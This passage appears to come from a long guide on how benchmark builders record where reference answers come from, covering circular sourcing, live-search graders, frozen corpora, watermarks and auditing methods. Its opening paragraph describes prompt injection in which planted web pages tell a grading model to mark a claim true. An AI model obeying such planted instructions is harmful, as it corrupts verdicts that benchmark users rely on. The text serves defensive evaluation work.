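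A planted page can also contain instructions for the grader, such as an order to mark a claim true. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read. Models are getting much better at ignoring such instructions. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder outside test that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate for attackers was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. We can't infer much from either result about how well models handle false dates, because a page that gives the wrong year for a lighthouse contains no instruction to ignore.

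### When a model reads its own answers

Druck and Smith ran 1,528 of Graphite's simulations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered a question ten times, and one or more of its answers became articles that the same model used as sources in later rounds.

In 79.6% of the simulations, the ten answers ended up nearly identical. For questions such as which Twitch streamers are best, this meant all ten named the same people. In the largest experiment, which had 742 questions and used a search tool to choose the references, the share of questions with identical lists rose from 7% to 74%. When Druck and Smith added no new articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

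The models relied heavily on articles made from their own answers. In the second round of one simulation, such an article made up 10% to 20% of the references but had a citation rate of 38.9%. The rate was 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for those it classed as human-written.

The simulations show a loss of diversity but no evidence that wrong answers became more common, because none of the questions were factual ones with a single correct answer. Druck and Smith also added only the model's own articles to the references, whereas people would keep publishing other pages.

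### Do search tools and graders prefer model-written text?

A preference for model-written pages could make all these problems worse. The evidence is clearest for neural retrievers, which are models that find passages by meaning instead of matching words. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these retrievers on 14 datasets containing human-written passages and model-written versions with the same meaning.

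Five of the retrievers, trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, ranked the model-written versions higher on every dataset, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results, and some ranked human writing much higher. After the team trained three of those eight on relevance examples, their rankings shifted towards model-written text on most datasets.

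The team suggests that retrievers learn to favour the style of model-written text because passages labelled relevant also tend to be more fluent and predictable. This is plausible, but predictability alone had very little effect on rankings (correlations of about −0.02 to −0.03). *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes earlier research in which word-matching methods such as BM25 showed no consistent preference. Yu and colleagues found that BM25 did favour synthetic pages, but they had told the model to include distinctive keywords from the originals.

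These results matter most to developers who run a retriever on a private collection of pages. They are less useful for predicting Google's behaviour, since commercial search engines also use signals such as links and site reputation.

Druck and Smith's simulations suggest that the models reading the search results favour their own answers more than model-written text in general. After the researchers controlled for eight measures of quality, being made from the model's own answer raised a page's citation rate by about 26 percentage points. Among the original pages, those written by AI were not cited at a significantly different rate from the others. The simulations can't show whether the models favoured the content of their own answers or the style.

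Citing a page is also different from judging a claim true, so this isn't direct evidence about graders. It is still a good reason to regrade a sample with another developer's model. If the first grader accepts more of its own model family's claims than the second grader does, someone should read the pages it relied on for those verdicts.

### Saving the search results

Live-search grading is much easier to check when the builder saves the evidence. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, has a detailed protocol for this. Every search has a date filter meant to exclude pages published after 15 April 2026. The system stores the full response, including the ranked addresses and snippets, under a code calculated from the query, the settings and the date limit. Later runs use the stored response and search the live web only if there isn't one.

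If the search responses are stored, anyone who regrades the same outputs with the same queries gets the same evidence. This works less well for a new model, because its answers contain new claims, which lead to queries with no stored response. Those searches go to the live web, perhaps a year after the others. The fairest approach is to grade all the models together and, when a new one arrives, to regrade the old outputs with fresh searches too. At the costs Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured, regrading 500 answers would cost about $34 with BAFE and $250 with SAFE.

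Some teams replace live search with a fixed corpus. *IUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long answers, used only 50 of LongFact's 2,280 prompts, chosen because their subjects had Wikipedia articles. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported statements and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Longer answers have more statements of both kinds, which raises these correlations, so the two graders may disagree about individual facts more than one would expect from the figures.

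Builders who keep live search should record the search provider, the time, each query and the ranked results, as *VistaHop* (2026) does for its visual search tasks. If the grader opens pages, builders should also save the full text, because a snippet may leave out the sentence that decided the verdict. The record should also include the grader's version and its reason for each verdict.

The right date limit depends on what the builder wants to exclude:

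| Exclude pages published after | What this keeps out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Nearly all chatbot text | Older human errors |
| The benchmark's publication | Pages planted by people who have read the questions | Earlier model-written pages |
| The tested model's release | Most pages written by that model | Pages written by its predecessors |

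The earliest date limit is the safest for old facts but useless for recent ones. Any date limit can fail if the page's date is wrong. Most web pages have no date, and an owner can rewrite a page from 2015 without changing its date. For important claims, a builder can look for an archived copy from before the limit or use Wikipedia's edit history.

The saved evidence also lets the builder compare runs over time. Graders can give different verdicts on the same evidence, so the builder should first grade a fixed set of claims twice using the same saved pages. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts change between those two runs, and 80 change after a new search six months later, roughly 60 of the changes probably come from the new evidence.

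Someone should then read the pages behind the changed verdicts. At Marrow Point, a grader might switch from 1928 to 1934 because an archive has put the keeper's log online, which would be an improvement. If it switched from 1934 to 1928 because three new travel sites repeat the same sentence, the cause would probably be circular reporting. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, so builders should publish the date of the search with every score and release the saved results where copyright allows.

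## Building reference answers with recorded provenance

A builder who stores reference answers, unlike a live-search grader, can choose each source in advance, save a copy and keep a provenance record of every step from the source to the answer. Builders have six main ways to get answers of known origin, and most benchmarks need more than one.

| Choice | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
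| Primary sources | Time and expertise | Mistakes in the record itself |
| Pages archived before late 2022 | Missing pages and outdated facts | Human errors, including citogenesis |
| Edit histories | Slow reading, and few sites publish them | Copying that happened on other sites |
| Frozen corpora | Collecting and checking thousands of documents | Errors already in the documents |
| Fresh questions | Constant replacement | New errors, and old facts behind new questions |
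| Invented worlds | Writing the software that generates them | Knowledge of the real world |

### Primary sources

The best source for a reference answer is usually a primary one, such as a birth register, an instrument reading, a court judgment or the keeper's log at Marrow Point.

Such records are slow to use because they may be in an archive, in old handwriting or behind a fee. Automated tools also tend to skip them. In *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024) built a GPT-4o system for the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC and examined 20 of its results closely. The system often relied on newspapers and other unofficial sources, whereas AVeriTeC's annotators seemed to prefer government ones. Newer models may choose better sources, but builders who use a model to collect them should still ask specifically for registers and official documents.

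A primary source can also be wrong, because a keeper can write down the wrong date. Digitisation can add errors, as it did with "vegetative electron microscopy", so an image of the page is worth saving along with its text.

A company's current website isn't quite a primary source for an old product. Casio now gives 1989 as the F-91W's release year, but a catalogue printed in 1989 would be better evidence, because nobody could have changed it later to match other websites.

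### Pages archived before late 2022

When no primary source is available, a builder can use pages that an archive saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The date the archive saved the page matters more than the date printed on it. A copy from 2021 could still contain model-written text, since GPT-3 already existed, but such text was far less common then.

Copies from before the cutoff date still contain human errors. The last of these copies is usually the best, because editors had the most time to find mistakes. By October 2022, for example, Wikipedia's editors had corrected both the Casio and the toaster errors.

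Saved copies also go out of date. A boxer may have fought again, or historians may have found a better document. The builder can compare each saved copy with the current page and check only the answers that have changed. Some changes will be ordinary updates or corrections, and a few may be new errors.

A date limit has to apply to both the documents and the answers. AVeriTeC supplies about 1,000 saved documents for each claim, and its annotators worked from evidence available when the claim was made. Ullrich and colleagues found that some of these collections included fact-checks of the claim by PolitiFact or Factcheck.org. Their system used these articles to give the correct verdict, but the benchmark marked it wrong because the annotators had chosen a different label, often "not enough evidence".

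### Finding when a claim entered an article

A wiki's edit history shows whether a claim is older than the source now cited for it. The builder finds the earliest version that contains the claim, notes any source the editor gave, and compares that version's date with the publication dates of sources added later. A source published before the claim appeared can't have copied it from that article. If the claim is older than every source cited for it, the builder should look for support elsewhere.

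A quick way to find the edit is to check whether the middle version contains the claim, then repeat with the half that must contain the change. Each check halves the number of versions left, so ten checks are enough for about 1,000 versions.

This shortcut fails if editors removed the claim and later restored it, as they did with "fluffle". A builder who opened a version from the years in between would find only the date the claim was restored. A program that searches every version avoids this error.

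The builder should search for the exact value, not just the topic. An article might have mentioned the Marrow Point lighthouse's electric lamp since 2006 but given the year 1928 only since 2024. The builder then needs to check the 2024 edit, however old the rest of the paragraph is.

An edit history doesn't cover what happened on other sites. If the 2024 editor took 1928 from the tourism site, the history may show the citation but not where the site got the date. Few newspapers publish their edits, so the builder has to look for archived copies of their articles. This can take a long time for one answer, so it makes sense to start with answers that have no primary source.

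### Frozen corpora for search tasks

A test of search needs a large collection of documents, most of which don't contain the answer. If the builder saves the whole collection, every model can search the same pages.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. BrowseComp came with answers but no links to supporting pages, so the team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue.

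o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions. The team dropped another 137 because it couldn't download at least one of the pages, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions and marked the passages that supported each clue. They confirmed 830. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. The team also added pages from related Google searches as distractors, for a total of 100,195 documents.

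A fixed collection let the team separate a model's ability from the quality of its search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with a neural retriever. Later researchers can also repeat the test. In June 2026, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* used the same documents and all 830 questions. Live searches can't be repeated this way, and *DR³-Eval* (2026) describes their changes over time as uncontrollable.

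Freezing the collection keeps later errors out but preserves the ones already there. BrowseComp-Plus includes pages from as late as 2025, so it may contain chatbot text written over more than two years.

The checks also began with the stored answer. If that answer was wrong, o3 was looking for pages that repeated the error, and students who found such pages could have approved the wrong answer. Their work is good evidence that the documents support the answers, as a search test requires, but weaker evidence that the answers are true.

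Benchmark builders can reduce the amount of chatbot text in their sources by using an older document collection. *RAVine* (2025) uses 10,960,555 web documents from MS MARCO V2.1, which is based on a collection released in 2021. Nearly all of these documents should therefore predate ChatGPT, but they can't be used for questions about recent events.

### Questions about events after training

Builders can also ask about events that happened after a model's training ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* tested how well this works for fact-checking benchmarks, in which a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim.

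The study collected 901 English claims that professional fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. It named the set ClaimReview2025Q4 and tested six models on it in four steps:

1. Each model wrote a fact-checking article about the claim from memory, without searching.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracted the individual pieces of evidence from this article and from the professional one.
3. A program paired the two sets of evidence to get the highest total similarity, then divided that total by the number of pieces in the professional article.
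4. The study flagged the claim as potentially contaminated if the result passed a threshold on all three of its similarity measures, one based on wording and two on meaning.

The flagged share ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In this study, "contaminated" means that a model had already learned much of the evidence, not that the reference answer was wrong or came from a model.

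Both figures are rough. When two people judged 180 of the claims, the measures based on meaning agreed with them on only 75.6% and 82.2%. Qwen's developer hasn't disclosed when its training data ends, so that model may have seen some of the claims. GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023, so earlier exposure to the claims can't explain its flagged share of 22.97%.

This is because people often make new claims about old facts. One claim from November 2025 was that Ronald Reagan had signed a law on emergency medical care in 1986. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run, which a model could reject without any recent news because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

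Prior knowledge seemed to help even when the models could search the web. All six were more accurate on their flagged claims, by 5.0 to 10.9 percentage points, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The flagged claims may also have been easier because more had been written about them.

The ranking changed too. On a measure that weights each type of verdict equally, Gemini 3 Flash came first on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 came first on the unflagged claims. But GPT-5.2 led DeepSeek by only 0.24 points there, so the new order at the top isn't reliable.

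Fresh questions still reduce leakage. All six models had lower average similarity scores on the new claims than on AVeriTeC's, the latest of which dates from October 2020. But fresh questions do much less to prevent circular sourcing, because a model's training date doesn't affect where the reference answer came from.

Suppose Marrow Point's lighthouse gets a new LED lamp in November 2026, and a benchmark builder asks how many years the lighthouse had used electric light by then. No model has seen the question, but if the builder takes the incorrect starting year of 1928 from Wikipedia, the reference answer will be 98 instead of 92.

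Models are more likely to have written the sources for entirely new facts, and several early reports of such a fact may all come from one announcement. A benchmark builder can reduce these risks by using official results, court rulings or measurements.

Fresh questions also need constant replacement. VERITAS, a fact-checking benchmark, adds claims every quarter, but XFACTA, another such benchmark, stopped updating in August 2025. Scores from different editions are hard to compare, because one quarter's claims may be easier than the next quarter's.

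### Invented worlds

A builder can avoid uncertain sources by inventing the facts. Roig (2025) does this with RIKER, a method described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*.

A program first fills a database with invented people, properties and payments. Templates turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations without using a language model. The questions come from the same database, so a program can calculate the answers, such as the total monthly rent on one landlord's leases. The same people appear in different kinds of document, so a question can require information from several kinds.

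No language model helps produce the answers, so no earlier model's error can enter them. If the questions leak, the builder can generate a new world of the same kind. Roig compared four such worlds. Scores for DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each varied by only 1.5 points across the worlds, while those for the much weaker Granite-4-Small varied by 6.1.

An invented world also makes it easy to ask about things that don't exist. If a tenant appears in no document, the only correct answer to a question about their rent is that it is unknown. On the real web, a builder can rarely be sure that a fact isn't recorded somewhere.

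Finding facts in documents and reporting that they are missing are evidently different skills. Roig asked ten models 150 questions about facts in the documents and 150 about facts that weren't there. DeepSeek V3.1 answered 95.1% of the first set correctly but made up answers to 17.3% of the second. GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% of the first set correctly and made up answers to only 2.1% of the second.

The answers are only as reliable as the software. If a template prints a lease's end date where the start date belongs, the documents will contradict the database, and models will lose points for reading them correctly. Reading a sample of the documents should reveal such errors.

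The larger limitation is that RIKER tests retrieval, not knowledge of the world. A model could score perfectly without knowing when any real lighthouse got electric light. Roig claims that a system that fails on these documents will also fail on real documents, but that passing doesn't guarantee success on them.

RIKER's documents also never contradict one another, whereas real sources often do. A benchmark builder could invent a lighthouse with a keeper's log that records the right year and three websites that copy the same wrong one, then test which year a model gives. Roig suggests adding deliberate contradictions in future work.

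### Signed credentials and watermarks

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file, usually an image or video. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and can include the file's origin, signer and editing history (Vela, 2026, *C2PA and Content Credentials Tools for Media Verification 2026*).

The signing software calculates a code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. A valid credential therefore shows that the holder of the secret key signed this version of the file and made the attached statements about it.

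Recorded provenance doesn't show that a source's statements are true. If an archive signed its scan of the Marrow Point log, a builder could confirm that the image was the one the archive published, but the keeper might still have written the wrong year. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) similarly argue in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* that provenance technology can't decide for people what to believe.

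Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many programs and websites discard them when resizing or converting an image. Some people also have good reasons to remove them. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to send footage to reporters anonymously. Her editing software had asked for her name and email address, so the footage's credentials might identify her.

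In *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Kanchwala describes Anthropic's text watermark as a secret statistical pattern in Claude's word choices. The watermark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages.

A simplified example shows why a watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. Suppose a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model chooses from the favoured group 60% of the time. People who don't know the key do so about 50% of the time. A watermarked text of 1,000 words would have about 600 favoured words, and fewer than one in a billion human-written texts of that length would have at least as many. A watermarked sentence of 20 words would have about 12, and so would about a quarter of human-written sentences of that length, counting those with more.

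Factual passages are hard to watermark because they leave a model few choices of words. A model that has to give the year of the electric lamp can't replace "1934" with a synonym. Reference answers are usually short and factual, so a watermark is least likely to work on the answer itself, though it may still work on the page the answer came from.

A detected watermark is good evidence that the wording came from a particular company's model, but it doesn't show where the facts came from. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that even text Claude has only proofread gets the mark. A watermark alone, like a detector's flag, isn't enough reason to reject a page.

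| | Content Credential | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it supports | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | That a particular company's model produced or edited the wording |
| How it gets lost | Screenshots, conversion, deliberate removal | Heavy rewriting, translation, quoting only a few words |
| What it leaves open | Whether the signer's statements are true | Whether the facts are true and where they came from |

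C2PA adoption grew in 2026 but remained uneven. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). In November, a credentials add-on for the web publishing software Drupal was still an early test version. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) warns that checking software can give a signed file the wrong verdict if it misses a problem.

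For text, the main cause was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic content where technically feasible. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed the EU's code on marking and began watermarking in August. TechRadar's *'I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'* suggests the same rules could push OpenAI and Google to follow.

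A missing mark does not establish a page's origin. The text may predate August 2026, come from a model without a watermark, or be a chatbot's answer that somebody rewrote. Most human-made files also have no credential.

A missing watermark at best slightly lowers the probability that a model wrote a page. Suppose models wrote 300 of 1,000 new pages, and a detector finds a watermark on 120 of those 300. Models wrote 180 of the 880 unmarked pages, or about 20%, compared with 30% before the check.

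### A complete provenance record

Here is what a full record could look like for the Marrow Point question. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | In what year did the lighthouse at Marrow Point change from oil to electric light? |
| Reference answer | 1934 |
| Claim | The keeper first lit the electric lamp on 14 October 1934 |
| Primary source | Keeper's log for 1931–1936, page 88, in the county archive |
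| Archive date | The builder saved an image of the page on 3 November 2026 |
| First known appearance | In the log, on the night itself; online, on 9 February 2026, when the archive published its scan |
| Chain of copying | From the log to the archive's scan, and from the scan to the reference answer |
| Second source | A local newspaper of 20 October 1934, whose reporter watched the lamp come on |
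| Conflicting claim | 1928, the year the harbour board voted for electric light |
| Origin of the conflict | A chatbot's history, published on the tourism site by March 2024; Wikipedia cited the site in June 2024, and a travel article copied Wikipedia in 2025. The site's owner confirmed the chatbot's role by email |
| Model involvement: finding sources | A model with a search tool found the archive's catalogue |
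| Model involvement: reading the log | Software transcribed the handwriting, and a person compared the result with the image |
| Model involvement: writing the question | A person wrote it, a model corrected the grammar, and a person confirmed that the meaning was the same |
| Model involvement: writing the answer | None |
| Model involvement: selection | None; the builder kept the question without testing how hard models found it |
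| Human check | A second person read the log without seeing the first person's answer |
| Date for re-checking | 1 November 2027, or earlier if the archive corrects its scan |

The record should include the rejected year because users will find it on Wikipedia and may report the reference answer, 1934, as a mistake. The ratings that intelligence analysts give to sources and claims would also be useful. A builder might rate this entry A2.

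Recording each use of a model separately is more informative than labelling the whole answer "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from correcting a comma to inventing a date. It also makes errors discovered later easier to trace. If the transcription software turns out to confuse handwritten 4s and 9s, the builder can find every answer that depended on it.

The re-check date should depend on the kind of fact. The name of a company's chief executive may need checking every month, while a lighthouse's history can probably wait a year or more.

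If each record takes half an hour, 1,000 questions will take 500 hours. A set of 250 would take 125 hours, but for a model that scores near 50%, the margin of error from the choice of questions would be about six points instead of three. That is too imprecise for ranking leading models, but it may be enough to estimate whether a model is broadly reliable. Builders could also write full records for answers from obscure sources and shorter ones for the rest.

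To limit test-set leakage, a builder can publish a sample of the records and keep the rest private. For each private record, the builder can publish a hash of the file, of the kind C2PA's signing software calculates, so that auditors can later confirm that nobody has changed it.

### Disclosing who revised the answers

Few benchmarks need a published history as long as Marrow Point's, but builders can at least report how much of the work models did. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It tests how well models understand computer science papers, using questions from peer reviewers and replies from the papers' authors.

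GPT-4o split the reviews into separate comments and replies. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote these as questions and answers, and GLM-4-Plus removed ones that seemed unsuitable. Human annotators then chose the better version without knowing which model had written it, or wrote their own if neither was good enough. The paper reports where the final versions in the validation and test sets came from:

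| | GLM | DeepSeek | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 29.20% | 52.15% | 18.65% |
| Answers | 11.99% | 22.48% | 65.53% |

This table shows that models supplied the wording of about four in five questions and a third of the answers. Without it, a reader might take "human-verified" to mean that people had written nearly everything. The facts were supposed to come from the authors' replies, and annotators checked that the final paper contained them. The larger training set, with 45,651 questions, had no human annotation.

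GLM and DeepSeek models might have an advantage on questions whose reference answers their predecessors worded. Any such advantage didn't put them ahead of GPT-5, which scored 68.2% on the main measure of correctness and completeness, compared with 56.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 53.0% for GLM-4.7. A smaller advantage would be hard to see in these totals. If a builder also labels each reference answer with the person or model that worded it, readers can compare a model's scores on questions where its own family worded the answer with its scores on questions where a person did.

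## Auditing a published benchmark for truth and for agreement

Few published benchmarks come with provenance records, so outsiders have to check the answers themselves to know how far to trust the scores. An auditor can estimate how many reference answers are wrong, find out which sources copied each other, test whether models repeat known errors, and compare scores on answers from older and newer pages.

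### Step 1: Re-check a random sample

The auditor draws questions at random and looks up each answer in a primary source before seeing the stored answer. An auditor who knows that the stored year is 1928 will tend to search for 1928. Ordinary web pages, which SimpleQA's third trainer used, aren't enough to catch copied errors.

Suppose 9 of 300 answers are wrong. The estimated error rate *p* is 3%, and the Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate:

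(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96, the value for a 95% interval, the range is about 1.6% to 5.6%.

If none of the 300 answers is wrong, the error rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no wrong answers about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 1% is a reasonable upper bound. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this bound. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, reports an upper bound of about 2.5% on the rate of missed faults, after a manual check of 119 entries found none in the reference answers.

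| Answers checked | Upper bound if none is wrong | 95% interval if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0–8.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6–5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.1–4.3% |

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that checking a claim from scratch cost about $7.50. At that price, checking 300 answers would cost $2,250, though searching archives probably costs more than searching the web.

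The auditor won't find a primary source for some answers. Suppose the auditor draws 340 questions and traces the answers to 300 of them. If 9 of the 300 are wrong, the error rate among traced answers is 3%, but the rate among all 340 could be from 2.6% to 14.4%. The untraced answers are the most likely to depend on a single unsigned page, so the auditor shouldn't replace them with easier questions without saying so.

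A benchmark graded by live search has no stored answers, so the auditor samples the grader's verdicts instead. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) did this with 300 claims and hid the automatic labels from the annotators. Where two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of one grader's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Both kinds of verdict need checking because this difference would not be visible in a single overall accuracy figure.

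### Why checking only suspicious answers isn't enough

Checking only the questions on which most models disagree with the reference takes less work than checking every question. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tried this on cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged 1,140 questions, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It marked the reference wrong in 23.8% of those 998 and right in 65.4%.

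In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), the proportions were nearly reversed. When a model and the reference linked a name to different database entries, two model judges called the reference wrong about 65% of the time. Neither figure is an error rate for a whole benchmark, because both come from questions selected for disagreement. This selection also misses wrong references that the models repeat.

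*RealCompanion* combines the two approaches. A model that had played no part in building the benchmark examined all 1,533 entries, and people then checked its findings against the original conversations. The 119 entries mentioned above came from those the model hadn't flagged. The audit led to 19 rewritten reference answers and 67 withdrawn entries, among other changes. This method works well when the auditor has a document that contains the truth. For facts about the world, people have to check the unflagged answers against primary sources, or they may miss the same errors the model missed.

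Some audits instead rely on what a model learned in training. For *PolyFact* (2026), a test of factual recall in 12 languages, Claude Opus 5 re-examined the test questions against "world knowledge", and people spot-checked the results. This is a sensible way to find bad translations and duplicate options. But if Claude learned a false date from the same pages that the reference answer came from, it will approve the date.

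Treating a model's answers as the truth also distorts comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that doing so overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

### Step 2: Look for copying through shared errors

Once the auditor knows the true answers, they can use the wrong ones to find which sources copied each other. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 paper about combining databases, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava worked out how much evidence of copying each match provides. Two careful sites should both give the correct year for the Marrow Point lighthouse's change to electric light, even if neither copied. But there are many possible wrong years, so two sites that give the same one have probably copied.

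Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten false values, so it gives each false value 1% of the time. Two independent sources then give the same false value with probability 10 × 0.01², or 0.1%. If one source copies everything from the other, they share a false value whenever the original is wrong, which is 10% of the time. Copying therefore makes a shared false answer 100 times as likely.

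When two sources give the same true answer, that is almost no evidence that one copied the other. If each source is right 90% of the time, both give the true answer 81% of the time when they are independent (0.9 × 0.9) and 90% of the time when one copies the other.

Most copiers also add something of their own. Dong and colleagues' default assumption was that a copier takes 80% of its values from elsewhere:

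| What two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies 80% | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 81% | 88.2% | × 1.09 |
| The same false answer | 0.1% | 8.0% | × 80 |
| Different answers | 18.9% | 3.8% | × 0.2 |

Suppose a benchmark uses the tourism site and a travel blog as its two domains for Marrow Point. The auditor starts with a 20% probability of copying and compares the two sites' entries on 20 lighthouses. The sites agree on 18. If all 18 shared answers are true, the probability of copying falls to 4%. If one is false, it rises to 77%, and if two are false, to 99.6%. The benchmark's own questions may not include enough facts from both sites, so the auditor may have to look up other lighthouses.

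If the true answers aren't known, a program can alternate between estimating them and estimating which sources copied from others. It starts with a guess about the copying, gives suspected copies less weight in a vote on each fact, and uses the result to improve the guess. Dong and colleagues tested this on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books, a primary source for authorship.

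| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by each store's accuracy | 79% |
| Vote that discounts copies | 83% |
| Vote that uses both | 87% |

Being widely copied was a poor sign of accuracy. A simple vote among ten of the stores that others seemed to copy most gave the right answer for only 58% of the books.

The calculation overstates the evidence for copying when one mistake is much more likely than the others. The harbour board voted for electric light in 1928, so two writers could easily read about the vote and both give that year by mistake. If 6% of independent sources would give 1928, a second source is only about 17 times as likely to repeat it under complete copying as under independence (1 ÷ 0.06), instead of 100 times. A shared wrong year with no obvious explanation is stronger evidence of copying.

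Two sites may also share errors because their writers asked similar chatbots. The auditor should count such sites as one source too, and start by checking the answers that depend on them.

### Step 3: Ask questions with a known false answer

The auditor can test models directly with questions that have a widely repeated false answer and a correct answer confirmed by a primary source. Some questions can come from the citogenesis cases described earlier, and others from the wrong reference answers found in the random sample. The auditor classifies each reply as correct, the known false answer, another error, or no answer.

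Models look better than they are when tested on famous hoaxes. A model may give the correct year for the Casio watch because its training data included reports of the error. TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of popular misconceptions, has a similar problem, and Haas and colleagues consider it saturated. Unpublicised errors make a better test, and they stay useful longer if the auditor keeps them private.

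A model can also give the known false answer without having read it anywhere. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) discusses a SimpleQA question about the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve. The reference answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. By the paper's measure, the phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong organisation as with the right one, so several models could make this mistake independently.

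Such mistakes can occur even when a model has learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer, such as a description of one scientist that suggests a more famous one. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models often answered questions about the separate facts correctly but still chose the wrong person.

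The auditor therefore needs control questions. Suppose another harbour board voted for electric light in 1911, the lamp came on in 1915, and no website confuses the two dates. If models give 1928 for Marrow Point much more often than they give 1911 for the other lighthouse, the false pages are a likely cause. With 100 such pairs, a model might give the circulating false answer 30 times and the equivalent false answer on the control questions 12 times. Subtracting the 12 gives an estimate of about 18 errors learned from the web, rather than 30.

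It helps to ask each question several times. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used five samples per question. A model that answers 1928 every time has probably learned that year or strongly favours it, while one that gives five different years is guessing.

### Step 4: Compare answers from early and late sources

If model-written errors are entering the references, newer models may have inflated scores on questions whose reference answers come from recent pages. The auditor can test this by splitting the questions by the date each source first contained the answer, such as before and after ChatGPT's release, and comparing the scores.

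A simple comparison will probably mislead, because models have more trouble recalling recent facts. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for research papers on many topics. 74.1% of the citations failed a database check when the request was for recent work, compared with 55.0% for classic work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the free-text question with the lowest average score was about which judge had written a 2025 ruling.

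The difficulty of recent facts lowers scores on late sources, while repeated errors raise them. The two effects can cancel out, so equal scores don't show that a benchmark is free of circular answers. Other differences can mislead too:

| Difference between early and late sources | Possible effect on scores | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Late pages describe newer facts | Lower on late sources | Use only facts from before 2020 |
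| Late pages cover more obscure subjects | Lower on late sources | Match subjects by how many pages mention them |
| Late sets contain more multiple-choice questions | Higher on late sources | Compare the same type of question |
| Late pages include corrections of old errors | Higher or lower, depending on what the model learned | Check both versions against a primary source |
| Models trained at different times | Newer models do better on late facts | Compare models with similar training dates as well |

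A cleaner test compares two versions of each question's source, a copy archived in 2022 and the current page, and keeps the questions on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 40 of 1,000 questions, and primary sources show that the current page is right on 28 and the archived copy on 12. The auditor then counts how often each model gives one of the 12 errors that entered the page after 2022. Since the question stays the same, the difficulty of the subject can't explain the result.

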